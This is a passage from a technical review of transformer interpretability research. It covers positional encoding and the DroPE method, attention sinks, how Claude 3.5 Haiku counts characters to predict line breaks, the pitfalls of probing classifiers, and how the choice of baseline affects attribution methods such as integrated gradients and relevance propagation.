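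*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) tests this more directly, using models trained on sequences whose important positions were at the beginning or at the end. With rotary or sinusoidal encoding (fixed position vectors made of sines and cosines), the models learned both patterns. With only a causal mask, they learned a bias towards the beginning but not towards the end. The paper concludes that the mask favours early tokens rather than acting as a full positional encoding.

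Repeated averaging can produce a preference for the first token. After one layer of even attention, the vector at the third position is an even mix of the first three tokens. In the second layer, that position averages three vectors: the first token alone, an even mix of the first two, and an even mix of all three. The three tokens' shares become 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, and further layers increase the first token's share.

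Gelberg and colleagues found that slow learning is another obstacle. At the start of training, all the token vectors are short and therefore close together, so their averages are close together too. The team proved that in a NoPE model this uniformity persists through the layers and limits how fast heads can develop positional patterns. They also measured the gradients that would push a head towards attending to the current or the previous token. These were smaller in NoPE models than in rotary ones, and the gap grew with depth.

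At 1.3 billion parameters, Haviv and colleagues' NoPE models did worse than their ALiBi models, with perplexity 0.33 higher on texts of 256 tokens and 0.81 higher on texts of 2,048. The crowding of late positions may contribute to this gap, although ALiBi's built-in preference for recent tokens could help however precise the position signal is.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether models can handle longer inputs than they trained on, and models without positional encoding (NoPE) had the best average rank. They trained models of about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, such as copying and addition. In most of these, the models trained on problems up to length 20 and were tested on problems up to length 40. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) describes this as an extremely weak ability to generalise, given the short lengths. *A Formal Framework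 for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* adds that the models with absolute encodings had never trained on the later positions. In its own tests, where all positions occurred in training, absolute encodings did better than NoPE.

### Dropping rotary encoding after pretraining

If positional encoding mainly speeds up learning, a model might be able to do without it later. Gelberg and colleagues tested this with DroPE, which removes rotary encoding from every layer of a trained model and then briefly continues training at the original text length.

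They first trained models of half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens. For the DroPE model, they removed rotary encoding after 14 billion tokens and let the model adjust over the remaining 2 billion. It ended with the same perplexity as the model that kept rotary encoding, and a lower perplexity than the model that never had it.

The team then gave the models texts twice as long as those in training and asked them to retrieve facts hidden there. The table gives success rates in per cent when the question asks for the facts under several keys, for the fact under one key among many, or for all the facts under one key:

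| Model | Several keys | One key among many | All facts for one key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotary with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| NoPE throughout | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| Rotary and NoPE layers mixed | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

DroPE did best on all three tasks, though it still failed more than half the time. The plain rotary model failed completely, because at these lengths its slow slices reach angles that never occurred in training. YaRN avoids the new angles by slowing these slices, but this shifts the scores of heads that match content over long distances. In a separate test, Gelberg and colleagues found that a YaRN model retrieved no more than a model whose text they had cut to the training length.

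The method also worked on existing models. SmolLM, which has 360 million parameters and was pretrained on 600 billion tokens, recovered over 95% of its original performance on short texts after less than 5 billion further tokens. On a simpler retrieval test with long texts, it scored 74.9%, compared with 48.3% with YaRN. The SmolLM run also normalised queries and keys to keep training stable. After 20 billion further tokens, Llama 2 7B averaged 26.1 on three long-text tasks, compared with 21.9 for the best rescaling method.

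These results show that a model can learn with rotary encoding and then work without it. They don't reveal what replaces the rotation. The model might use running averages of the kind described above, or it might learn to depend less on exact order.

Mixed designs, such as the released model SmolLM3, keep the rotation permanently but only in some layers. The half-billion-parameter comparison included one mixed model, RNoPE-SWA, which alternates NoPE layers with rotary layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens. SWAN-GPT is a related design. The rotary layers can supply precise local order, while the NoPE layers match content over any distance without using rotation angles unseen in training. RNoPE-SWA's low scores are therefore surprising, but one small model is weak evidence against the approach.

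### What the mask adds to rotary encoding

Rotary models have a causal mask too, so their attention can depend on absolute position even though rotary scores depend only on distance. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace part of this to the softmax. If a head's score is f(d) for a token d places back, the weight that position i gives to position j is

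A_ij = exp(f(i − j)) / Z_i

where Z_i is the sum of exp(f(d)) over all the tokens that position i can attend to. At later positions, the sum has more terms.

In a head where exp(f(d)) starts at 1 and halves with each step back, the sum Z_i is 1 at the first position, 1.5 at the second and 1.75 at the third, and it approaches 2. The weight on the current token is then 1.00, 0.67 and 0.57 at those positions. By the tenth position it is within 0.001 of its limit of 0.5, so only the first few positions differ noticeably.

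Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position helps explain the variation in attention scores after allowing for distance. In Llama 3.2 3B, it explained an extra 30% of the variation for the first five positions, 8% for the next seven and only 0.3% beyond position 200. Removing the mask from the trained model reduced the figure for the first five positions to 11%. They attribute this drop to the softmax denominator, and the remaining 11% to position information in the residual stream.

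This division into two sources is doubtful. The measure is defined on scores before the softmax, so the softmax denominator in the same layer cannot affect it. Removing the mask can therefore change these scores only through what earlier layers write into the residual stream, which is supposed to be the other source. The reported figures for Mistral 7B also conflict. By one count, 12% of the effect remains after the mask is removed, but in a layer-by-layer count, about half or more remains in every layer.

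Removing the direction in Llama 3.2 1B that best predicts position reduced the effect by only 3%, so the positional information isn't confined to that direction. Ruscio and colleagues didn't test whether this information changes the models' predictions.

### Why the first token is special

Under a causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends only on the first token. Llama and Mistral models place the same start marker before every text, so this vector is constant. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed that it didn't vary across eight prompts.

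The vector also becomes extremely long. In Llama 3.2 3B, its length grows from 1.1 in the embedding table to about 594 within the first few layers, roughly 14 times the typical length at other positions. Normalisation removes this difference in length before each layer uses the vector. But ordinary updates barely change the direction of such a long vector, so heads in every later layer receive nearly the same normalised vector from that position.

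Such a stable vector suits an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so any attention it doesn't need for copying must still fall on some token. A fixed vector adds the same thing whatever the text, and later layers can allow for that.

Models evidently differ in how far the sink is tied to the start marker rather than to the first position. When Ruscio and colleagues moved the marker to position 8 (counting from zero) in Llama 3.2 1B, 92% of the strongest head's attention went to the marker on average, though one head still gave 59% to the first position. When a random uncommon token replaced the marker, the first position got less than 5%. Qwen 2.5 3B has no start marker, yet it has a head that gives nearly all its attention to whatever token comes first. In LLaMA 7B, Ning and colleagues tried each vocabulary token in the first position, and the great majority produced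 a very long vector.

Ruscio and colleagues also argue that sinks don't collect information about the text, because a probe couldn't predict the topic from the positions that received the most attention. When the sink is at the first position, the mask prevents it from receiving anything from later tokens. A sink can still pass on the identity of the first token. In one head of Qwen 2.5 3B, that identity explained 91% of the variation in the main component of the head's output.

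A sink also changes the counting signal. Suppose that the start marker attracts w times as much attention as any other token. Its weight at position i is then w / (w + i − 1):

| Position | Weight if w = 1 | Weight if w = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.917 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.5025 |
| 101 | 0.0099 | 0.5000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.091 |

With w = 100, the difference between positions 100 and 101 is about 25 times as large as with even attention, but early positions are harder to tell apart. Several heads with sinks of different strengths could together cover a long range of positions.

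### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found heads that divide up a range in much this way, with line breaks as their sinks. They were studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Anthropic first published the study in October 2025.

To predict where a line of fixed-width text will break, the model has to count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. No positional encoding can supply the character count, because encodings count in tokens, which vary in length. One line of ten tokens might have 30 characters and another 60. The network has to compute character position from the content of the tokens.

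The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

The calculation starts in the embedding table, where a token's row contains information about its length in characters. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way for one head to add up these lengths. The head gives each token since the last line break a fixed share of attention, say 0.05, and the rest goes to the break, which contributes nothing. If each token's value is proportional to its length, tokens of 4, 7 and 3 characters produce an output proportional to 0.05 × (4 + 7 + 3) = 0.7. With this share the head could count at most 20 tokens, because 20 tokens use up all of its attention.

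The real heads in the first layer are less exact. One attends to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line and outputs an estimate of 5 to 20 characters. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens and outputs an estimate of about 40, which it lowers if those tokens are short and raises if they are long. Other heads switch at different points in the line. The combined output of five such heads predicts the character count with an R² of 0.93 (1 is perfect), and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 0.97.

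Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after the first few layers for each character count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A dictionary of sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, divides the curve into ten overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. A linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985 even though the averages don't lie along a straight line, because it only needs one direction along which the count increases.

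The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct without requiring very long vectors, much like the helix in GPT-2's position table. It also lets a head compare two counts by rotation. The model stores the width of each line at the line break, on a similar curve. In a simplified picture with both curves as circles, count c has the angle ωc and width k has the angle ωk. A head that turns one of them by ωε produces the score

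cos(ω(k − c − ε))

This is largest when k − c, the number of characters left, equals ε. The head then attends strongly to the line break, which signals that the end of the line is near.

The measured weights fit this picture. In the residual stream, the directions for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one such head applies its query and key weights, the direction for each count has a similarity close to 1 with the direction for a slightly larger width. A single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines about three heads with different offsets. Later layers represent the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

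Interventions confirmed that the model uses the count. Removing the six dimensions from an early layer raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, the researchers used a prompt with a 50-character line limit in which the last line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", didn't fit. Replacing the part of the residual stream in those six dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break, as did replacing the estimate of characters left.

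The mechanism also predicts a specific mistake. Some of the counting heads attend to both line breaks and "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes. When the team inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it and the model no longer favoured a line break. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect. Those that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

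## What probes find in the early layers

Probes have recovered absolute position from models without positional encoding and the character count from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most claims about grammar and meaning in the early layers also rest on probes. A successful probe shows that a probe of its kind can recover a property from those hidden states, on text like its test set. It doesn't show that the layers computed the property, because the token's identity alone may determine it.

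### Accuracy that comes from the probe

Suppose that a probe learns word classes from the hidden states for "the dog bites the man" and then labels every word of "the man bites the dog" correctly. It may have found a direction that nouns share, or it may have recognised each word and memorised its label. To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs. For these sentences, the labels might be:

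| Word | Real label | Random label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the | determiner | noun |
| dog | noun | verb |
| bites | verb | noun |
| man | noun | determiner |

A probe that memorises each word's label gets 100% on both the real labels and the random ones. Nothing in the language links "dog" to its random label, so the score on random labels must come from memorising, and the score on real labels may too. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on the random ones.

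The experiment tested probes for 45 word classes on newspaper sentences, using the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Making the hidden layer much smaller lowered the score on random labels to 80.6% and hardly changed the score on real ones. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably raise selectivity. Barez and colleagues explain that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe relied on the property or on something incidental.

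Linear probes can also memorise which class each token belongs to. With vectors of length d, a linear probe can fit any division of d + 1 tokens into two classes, unless their vectors all lie in one hyperplane. About a thousand common words make up most of ordinary text, so a probe on vectors of length 1,000 can classify most of that text correctly by memorising the classes of those words.

Two papers criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task, so the ideal learner for that task would only memorise labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. Its own method, which prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier on its states, scored 74.48% on a control task.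 That score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the same study suggested otherwise.

The second objection is sound, because hidden states contain word identity and the random labels depend only on that. But the same dependence makes control tasks useful near the input, where they measure how easily a probe can recover a word's identity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) deals with memorising differently, by replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The total includes the bits needed to describe the probe or to send the examples it learns from, so a probe that memorises labels word by word needs a long message. The study reports that this measure, unlike selectivity, doesn't require researchers to tune the size of the probe.

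### From word vectors to syntax

The best-known study of what each layer contains is Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. The researchers gave their first probe only BERT's layer 0, which holds the token vectors before any context, their second probe layers 0 and 1, and so on up to layer 24. If Δ(l) is the improvement from adding layer l, the average layer at which improvements arrive is

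expected layer = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l), for l = 1 to 24

By this measure and a second one, word class came first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software performed these steps in much the same order.

The expected-layer sums leave out layer 0, where the probe already labelled 89% of word classes correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy then rose to 93% at layer 1, 95% at layer 2 and 97% at layer 5. The expected layer would be (1 × 4 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 2) / 8 = 2.25, although 89 of every 97 correct labels needed only the token vectors. The finding that BERT handles word class early therefore applies only to the minority of words whose class the probe couldn't identify from the token vector alone. Even for coreference, token vectors were sometimes enough. In one sentence,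 the probe used them alone to link two occurrences of "he".

The second measure lets a probe use all the layers and records how much weight it puts on each. These weights were largest in layers 9 to 20, while most of the improvements came in layers 1 to 7. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvements to shortcuts, since shallow statistics are enough to guess many cases. So a property can become readable long before the layer where it is clearest. Individual sentences also departed from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation, the team, only after identifying it as the thing being smoked.

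Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers shows how much a word-vector baseline matters. They added an untrained LSTM that mixed neighbouring word vectors with random weights. The table gives linear-probe results for word class in per cent:

| Hidden states | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
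| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer looks best on accuracy alone, and the second looks hardly better than random weights. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read near the input, so probes there can rely on it more. The second layer's higher selectivity fits this explanation, but doesn't prove that the layer represents word class better, because selectivity also rises when word identity merely becomes harder to read.

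*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) used layer 0 as a baseline for a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, and trained probes on both single layers and mixtures of layers. Single-layer probes can show that a layer has lost information, which a cumulative probe misses because it can still use the layers below.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) extended such comparisons to 25 models and six languages. It separates lexical identity, which "walk" and "walked" share, from inflection, which "walked" and "jumped" share. Lexical identity was prominent in the early layers. Deeper in the network, linear probes recovered less of it than non-linear probes did. Linear probes could recover inflection throughout the network. The early layers need not have interpreted the sentence to produce either result. "Walked" is a past form in nearly every context, so its embedding row can supply both properties.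 "Put", which doesn't change in the past tense, would be a better test of whether a layer has used the context.

### Splitting position from context

A probe looks only for the property that its labels define. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, used averages instead. They ran GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2 7B on thousands of text samples and split the hidden state at position t of text c into four parts:

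h_c,t = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_c,t

Here μ is the average over all texts and positions. The position part, pos_t, is the average over all texts at position t, minus μ. The context part, ctx_c, is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ. The residual is what remains. With one number per hidden state (all invented), the calculation looks like this:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
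| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text A | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Text B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The global mean is 4, the position parts are −1 and +1, and the context parts are +3 and −3. The value 9 is therefore 4 + 1 + 3 plus a residual of 1.

Plotted in order, the position parts form a smooth and often spiral curve in most layers of all four models. The estimated number of dimensions averages between about 9 and 13 across layers. In GPT-2 it falls from 15 at the input to about 10 in the later layers. The curve's size and its separation from context vary much more between models:

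| Model | Position signal | Relative size at input | Average relative size | Overlap with context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | learned vectors | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | learned vectors | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Relative size compares the position part with the whole state, after subtracting μ, but only along the strongest direction of each. The value of 1.00 for GPT-2 therefore means that the input vectors vary most along a direction of position, though tokens can still contribute. BLOOM and Llama 2 add no position vectors at the input, so their later layers must build most of the position part.

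The number of dimensions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same method finds 6 or 7 dimensions at the input of BLOOM and Llama 2, where there is no position signal. These must come from chance or from which tokens tend to occur at which positions. In most later layers of Llama 2, the position part also lies almost entirely along a single direction. Song and Zhong removed only the first token, so a few other extremely long vectors near the start of a text could have produced this pattern.

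The last column gives the cosine similarity between the position and context parts. Song and Zhong compare it with a random baseline of about 0.1 and conclude that the two parts are nearly orthogonal in general. That holds for GPT-2 and BERT, but BLOOM and Llama 2 are above the baseline, and Llama 2 reaches 0.32 on Wikipedia text.

"Context" is a broad name for a part that has only one vector per text. These vectors cluster by document, so they mostly reflect topic. Most of what distinguishes "dog" from "bites" within a sentence falls into the residual. Song and Zhong say the residual is not negligible, but they did not study it closely. Their method separates position from topic but leaves the meaning of individual words mixed with everything else in the residual.

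The curve seems to come from the model rather than the texts, because BLOOM produced a similar one for random tokens. Its smoothness depends on the training data. In a small transformer that learned only addition, the ten slowest waves accounted for about half of the similarity pattern between positions, compared with 99% in GPT-2.

Song and Zhong also split the attention scores of some GPT-2 heads into products of these parts. Attention to neighbouring tokens came mainly from the product of two position parts, and attention to identical tokens from the product of the remaining parts. This is evidence that the split reflects part of how heads compute their scores, though the analysis doesn't measure the effect on the model's output.

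### Semantic roles with the embedding table frozen

Semantic roles are a harder test of meaning in the early layers than word class, because "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" contain the same tokens but have different agents. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small GPT-style models on Wikipedia text. They gave each model a question such as "Who took a walk?" followed by a sentence, and used a linear probe to mark where the answer starts and ends. The F1 score measures the overlap between the marked answer and the correct one.

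The main experiment compared pre-trained layers with random layers, keeping both frozen while training the probe and the token embeddings. A stricter version also froze the embedding table, except for the row of the marker that separates question and sentence. The table gives F1 in per cent, and parameter counts leave out the embeddings:

| Parameters | Random layers | Pre-trained layers | Gap | Gap with table frozen |
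| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 12.1 | −0.5 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 14.3 | 0.5 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 18.1 | 2.7 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 18.6 | 3.6 |

With the embedding table frozen, the gap shrank by about four-fifths in the largest model and disappeared in the two smallest. The two remaining gaps are statistically significant. The table can't have stored the missing role information, because it gives "dog" the same row in both sentences. Retraining the rows probably produced embeddings that the pre-trained layers could use better, much as trained embeddings made random transformers useful in Zhong and Andreas's experiments. Most of the original gap therefore depends on the pre-trained layers and the retrained rows together.

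Griffiths and Musolesi also probed each layer before any training on the task, which leaves the embedding table unchanged. These probes scored between 10 and 26% across layers and models. Throughout pre-training, the embedding layer scored about 10 points below the transformer layers. The best layer of the largest model reached about 30%, so a probe could get roughly two-thirds of that score from the embeddings, before any attention. A probe on the embeddings can't connect the sentence to the question, but it can learn that answers tend to begin with certain words.

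It is unclear which layer roles are easiest to read from. The best layer was at 92% of the network's depth in GPT-2 small, but at 17%, 33% and 42% in three Pythia models. The old description, with syntax in early layers and semantics in late ones, doesn't fit both model families.

The study also ablated neurons that responded to particular roles. Removing the agent neurons of GPT-2 small lowered the score for agents by 9.4 points, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. In GPT-2 medium, the drop was only 0.8 points. In the largest of the study's own models, the score rose by 14.4 points, but this result comes from a single run.

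In the 3.2-million-parameter model, neurons for the roles agent, location and manner were concentrated in the first two layers. Griffiths and Musolesi also ablated whole layers and found that, excluding the two-layer model, removing one of the first two did the most damage in 9 of 12 combinations of role and model. This is weak evidence that those layers compute roles, because removing GPT-2's first MLP severely harms performance on almost any task.

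### Function words as magnets

Probes need labels to train on, but Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, look for linguistic structure without them. They take one token in a text, compute the cosine similarity between its vector and the vectors of all the tokens, and fit a straight line that predicts the vectors' lengths from these similarities. If vectors that point the same way as the chosen token's tend to be shorter, they call the token a repelling magnet, and if they tend to be longer, an attracting one. The fit of the line (R²) gives the magnet's strength. The name describes only a correlation within one layer.

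The team analysed 100 English paragraphs in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 3B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. In the early layers, function words such as "the" and "was" were overwhelmingly repelling. Magnet strength correlated with whether a word was a function word or a content word; the correlation was as high as 0.8 and fell in deeper layers. For the four models with a causal mask, the team entered each paragraph twice and analysed the second copy, so that every token could draw on the whole text. The repetition may affect the result, because a model can predict nearly all of the second copy by copying from the first.

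Liu and colleagues interpret the early pattern as a sign that the layers organise syntax, but word identity could also explain it, since a word like "the" is a function word in every sentence. In the tied tables that Lopardo and colleagues measured, the most common tokens had shorter rows than moderately common ones. If the most common tokens also share a direction, they would count as repelling magnets before any layer had processed them. At least three of the five models (GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2) have tied tables. Computing magnet strength on the embedding rows alone would show how much the layers add.

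For a causal test, the team fine-tuned BERT for word-class tagging and for judging whether a text is positive or negative. They then replaced strong magnets with zeros at one layer, and compared this with zeroing the same number of random tokens. They removed repelling magnets in the early layers and attracting ones in the late layers. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Layer | Tagging, random | Tagging, magnets | Sentiment, random | Sentiment, magnets |
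| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74.0 | 6.8 | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| 3 | 85.8 | 42.7 | 89.6 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 85.1 |
| 12 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 69.6 |

Zeroing the vectors of early magnets clearly ruins tagging, but a tagger has to label every token, including the zeroed ones, whereas sentiment can still be judged without "the". Random tokens are also a poor comparison, because the magnets are mostly function words. Zeroing function words that aren't strong magnets would separate the effect of magnetism from the effect of losing function words.

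We can learn little about syntax from the late-layer results. At layers 10 and 11, tagging accuracy was 94.9% whether the team removed magnets or random tokens, higher than the 91.5% they report for the unmodified tagger. The tagging model may have had hardly any strong attracting magnets to remove in those layers. Testing the claim that late magnets matter for meaning but not for syntax would therefore require removing similar numbers of tokens in both tasks.

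### Correlated properties and unused directions

Restricting a probe's size doesn't help if the property it is meant to find correlates with one that is easier to read. Near the input, the easier property is mainly word identity, but it can also be position, since English agents usually come before the verb.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for position. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The first control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe that does better with the real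 labels than with the shuffled ones must have found something besides position.

The study scores probes by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and all 50 did better than their controls. Studies of syntax could use the same method by shuffling labels among words that occupy the same position in their sentences.

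No control on the labels can show that the model uses what a probe finds, as Tenney and colleagues acknowledged about their own results. The direct test removes the probe's direction from the hidden state. If w is that direction, scaled to length one, the new state is

h′ = h − (h · w) w

The researcher then runs the remaining layers on h′ and compares the change in output with the effect of removing a random direction.

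If the output hardly changes, the model doesn't depend on that direction at that point, but it may use the same information elsewhere, as Sharma and colleagues' bracket models did with nesting depth. If the output does change, w may have carried information besides the intended property. For example, a direction that separates nouns from verbs probably also helps to distinguish one noun from another.

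The evidence that early layers encode position is strong for models that add position vectors. In these models, position is a large and nearly separate part of the hidden state, and experiments on GPT-2's position-embedding table show that early heads use it. In rotary models, the position part starts near zero and is harder to separate from context. The evidence that early layers encode meaning mostly concerns properties that don't depend on the sentence, such as a token's usual word class. Context does change the early hidden states, for example when the model combines the pieces of a split word, but probes have found only modest traces there of who did what to whom.

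Keeping the token fixed would give a cleaner test of meaning in the early layers. "Love" has the same embedding row in "they love it" and "their love lasted". If half the examples are nouns and half are verbs, a probe on that row can't beat 50%, so any better score in a later layer must come from the surrounding words or from position. If the nouns and verbs also appeared at the same positions, only the surrounding words could explain a better score.

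## Why outputs are hard to attribute to the input stage

Changing a token while keeping its position fixed, or changing the position while keeping the token fixed, can show that the changed factor affects the output, but not always how much of the output it is responsible for. Undertrained tokens are an easy case, because a fault in one row of the embedding table can explain an odd answer. Most outputs depend on tokens and positions jointly, so there may be no single correct way to divide responsibility between them.

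### Two causes of one output

Suppose an attention head adds token strength times position strength to a logit. This simplifies attention, in which a weight that may depend on position multiplies a value that comes from a token. If the token strength is 2 and the position strength is 3, the head adds 6. Setting either strength to zero removes all 6, so crediting each with the amount its ablation removes gives a total of 12 for an output of 6.

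Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the credit so that it sums to the total of 6. Both factors start at zero, a researcher introduces them one at a time, and each factor's credit is its average contribution over the possible orders. The first factor introduced adds nothing, because the other is still zero, and the second adds 6, so each gets (0 + 6)/2 = 3. This equal split follows from the choice to weight both orders equally and doesn't show that the head contains two separate contributions of 3.

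The split also depends on which reference stands for absence. If the reference is a typical token and a typical position, each with strength 1, its output is 1, which leaves 5 units to explain. The token adds 1 if we add it first (from 1 × 1 to 2 × 1) and 3 if we add it second (from 1 × 3 to 2 × 3), so its average credit is 2. Position adds 2 or 4, so its average credit is 3, which is now more than the token's even though the head is the same.

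Outputs are hard to attribute to the input stage because later computations make token and position information interact. GPT-2 adds its position vectors to its token vectors. This addition doesn't cause the problem, but the attention scores multiply one such sum by another, so two of the four terms in the product depend on both token and position. The softmax and the MLPs create further interactions.

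### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

The gradient of a logit with respect to a token's embedding measures how the logit responds to a tiny change in that embedding. It can be close to zero even for an important token if the logit has levelled off. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the real input. With m steps, the score for token i is

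φ_i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_i F(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

Here F is the output, x_i is the token's embedding, b_i is the baseline vector that replaces it, and ∇_i is the gradient with respect to that token's vector. With enough steps, the token scores add up to F(x) − F(b).

In the product example, integrated gradients give the same answers as Shapley values: 3 and 3 from a baseline of zero, and 2 and 3 from a baseline of 1 and 1. But researchers generally apply the method to token embeddings and hold position fixed. The token then gets all 6, because position has become part of the function F. A rotary model has no position vector at the input, so integrated gradients on its embeddings always hold position fixed.

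An example without any interactions isolates the effect of the baseline. Suppose that a classifier adds up one number per token to decide whether a review is positive, with 4 for "great" and 1 for "film". Suppose also that it gives 0 to the zero vector, 2 to the padding token (which fills unused places in a batch of texts) and 1 to the average row. All these values are invented. The scores for "great film" are then:

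| Baseline | "great" | "film" | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero vector | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Padding token | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Average row | 3 | 0 | 3 |

"Film" counts for a positive verdict, against it or not at all, depending on the baseline.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline input that gives an output near zero, and suggests the zero vector for text because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. That reason is doubtful for transformers, since the rows of the untied OLMo embedding table had about the same length regardless of token frequency. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in integrated-gradients scores for a question-answering model, and suspected the zero baseline was the cause.

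The padding token is no safer as a baseline. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) points out that an untrained padding vector could by chance lie close to some words and far from others. It proposes the mask token instead, which models such as BERT learn to treat as a missing word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) compared a model's output on texts made only of mask tokens or only of padding tokens. At 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding. At a single token, it was 1.36 for the mask and 1.40 for padding, so neither was neutral at that length. An output near zero is still weak evidence of neutrality, because positive and negative effects can cancel.

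Models such as GPT-2 and Llama have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that such models never learned to treat a zero vector or a padding token as an absence of information. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the average row as another option, but it generally isn't the row of any token.

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes a variant that replaces one word at a time with the mask token and keeps the others fixed. The scores for that word then add up to the effect of masking it. If two words interact like the factors in the product example, each gets the full 6, so their joint effect is again counted twice.

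### Relevance propagation and the share for position

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from an output score and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among that layer's inputs. Its rules aim at conservation, which means that the total stays the same from layer to layer. Where the network adds two numbers, each gets a share in proportion to its size. If one entry of GPT-2's input is z = e + p, with e from the token and p from the position vector, the share for position is

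R(p) = R(z) · p / (e + p)

With e = 3, p = 1 and a relevance of 8, the token gets 6 and the position gets 2.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier versions of LRP for transformers lose the share for position. They redefine each input as a pair, made up of a token's embedding and a list of position signals, one for each layer that uses position. With learned position vectors, the list has one entry and the formula above applies. With rotary encoding, each layer's entry is the rotation that the layer applies to the token's query and key, and the rule is

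R(rotation) = ½ R(rotated query) + ½ R(rotated key)

A token's final score adds up the positive parts of its own relevance and of its position's relevance in every layer.

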